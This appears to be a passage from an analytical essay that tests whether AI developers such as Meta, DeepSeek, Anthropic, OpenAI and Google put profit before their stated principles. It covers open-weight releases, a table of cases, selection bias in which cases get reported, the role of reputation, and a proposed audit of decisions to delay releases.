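Meta and DeepSeek have both let anyone download the *weights* of their models, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Both companies presented this as a matter of principle. Releasing weights may conflict with safety, since a developer can't withdraw them afterwards, but it also seems to conflict with profit, because others can run the model without paying.

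Meta's principle of giving its AI models away mostly did not conflict with its interest. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. Meta earns its money from advertising. A good free model also makes it harder for rivals to charge high prices, and outside programmers improve it at no cost to Meta. In 2025, as Meta's spending on AI rose steeply, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release. This fits both the profit and the power approximations, which predict that a company's commitment to a principle will weaken as the principle becomes more expensive.

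DeepSeek's open releases are harder to explain, because models are its main product. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that releasing them openly was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that it earned respect and attracted talented people. The company can still charge for running its models, and foreign customers who would never send data to a Chinese company can run them on their own computers. These benefits may well be smaller than the sales it gives up. One of Ruthenis's readers considered open releases by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers unexpected from a pure power-seeker, but not evidence of concern for safety.

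### Which model fits which case

| Case | What the developer did | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing promise | Broke it within a year | Cynical model, helped by internal politics |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Dropped it before it applied | Cynical model |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Kept its principle despite a large expected cost | Constrained maximiser |
| Google's weapons pledge | Kept it for under seven years, then dropped it | Cynical model |
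| Mythos Preview | Limited access, at an unknown cost | Either |
| Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Obeyed the government | Not a test |
| OpenAI's lobbying | Called for regulation and resisted particular laws | Cynical model |
| Anthropic's lobbying | Backed laws that cost it little, and spoke out at some political cost | Mostly the cynical model |
| Meta's free models | Released them while it was cheap | Profit |
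| DeepSeek's free models | Released its main product | The founder's own aims, or a long-term bid for influence |

The cynical model fits more of these cases than the constrained model does, but the count is a poor basis for choosing between them, because several cases involve the same company and the cases are not a fair sample.

### How cases get chosen

Broken promises are more newsworthy than kept ones, so the public may overestimate how often AI developers put profit before principle. Suppose a developer faces 20 conflicts between the two, keeps its principles in 12 and breaks them in 8. If the public hears about three-quarters of the breaches but only a quarter of the cases in which the developer kept its principles, it will know of 6 breaches and 3 kept principles. It will conclude that the developer breaks its principles in two-thirds of conflicts, when the true figure is two-fifths.

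The bias can also favour developers, who publicise the sacrifices they want people to notice. Counting only broken pledges would rank a developer with no safety policy above one that partly kept an ambitious policy, because the first made no pledges to break.

People who argue about these models also choose the examples. Ruthenis asked whether anything in the previous four years had contradicted the cynical model, and could think of only one clear candidate, the Pentagon dispute. A reader suggested another: DeepMind's founders reportedly turned down a higher offer in 2014 and chose Google because it had promised them an ethics board. They apparently gave up money for a principle, whatever later became of the board. Asking for exceptions in this way tends to turn up the famous ones, so the answers are weak evidence of how common exceptions are.

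### Reputation

A reputation for principle can earn a developer money, so even an accurate figure for lost sales can overstate what the developer gave up. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Such a reputation may also make it easier to hire researchers, and a few excellent researchers can be worth more than a $200 million contract.

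Cynics can explain any sacrifice as marketing if some benefit followed it. To support that explanation, they need to show that the managers expected the benefit to exceed the cost. It is hard to believe that managers expected this in the Pentagon dispute, because the company risked the government trying to cut it off from its customers.

Reputation might still explain why Anthropic treated its two principles so differently. Amodei had publicly stated the company's limits on weapons and surveillance, they were easy to understand, and many employees cared about them. Giving way would have looked like surrender. The pledge to pause was technical and depended on disputed measurements, and Anthropic could replace it with a long document that had some merits. A forecaster who expects developers to keep simple, famous promises and renegotiate complicated ones would have predicted both decisions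 without judging the company's sincerity.

### A cleaner test

A better test would use a principle precise enough that outsiders could agree on whether the developer had broken it. Before deciding whether to keep it, the developer would estimate the cost of doing so, which would have to be large for a company of its size. Nobody outside would learn of the decision for a year or two, so the developer could not count on good publicity. No law would require either choice, and the developer could not change the principle in the meantime.

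Decisions about delaying releases could meet most of these conditions. Whenever a safety team asked to postpone a release, an outside reviewer would record the team's reason, the managers' estimate of the lost revenue, and the managers' decision. The reviewer would later publish the full list, including refused requests. Anthropic already plans to let outside experts see nearly complete versions of some of its risk reports, so a reviewer with this kind of access is plausible.

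Even a short list of decisions could help distinguish the two models. Suppose the cynical model implies that managers will accept one expensive delay in ten, and the constrained model implies seven in ten. The probability that they would accept exactly four out of five is about 0.05% under the cynical model and 36% under the constrained one. This calculation treats each decision as independent of the others, which is doubtful when the same few people make all of them. It also depends on safety teams continuing to request delays. If managers refuse the first few requests, the team may stop making them, so the reviewer would also need to ask its members which delays they had wanted but never requested.
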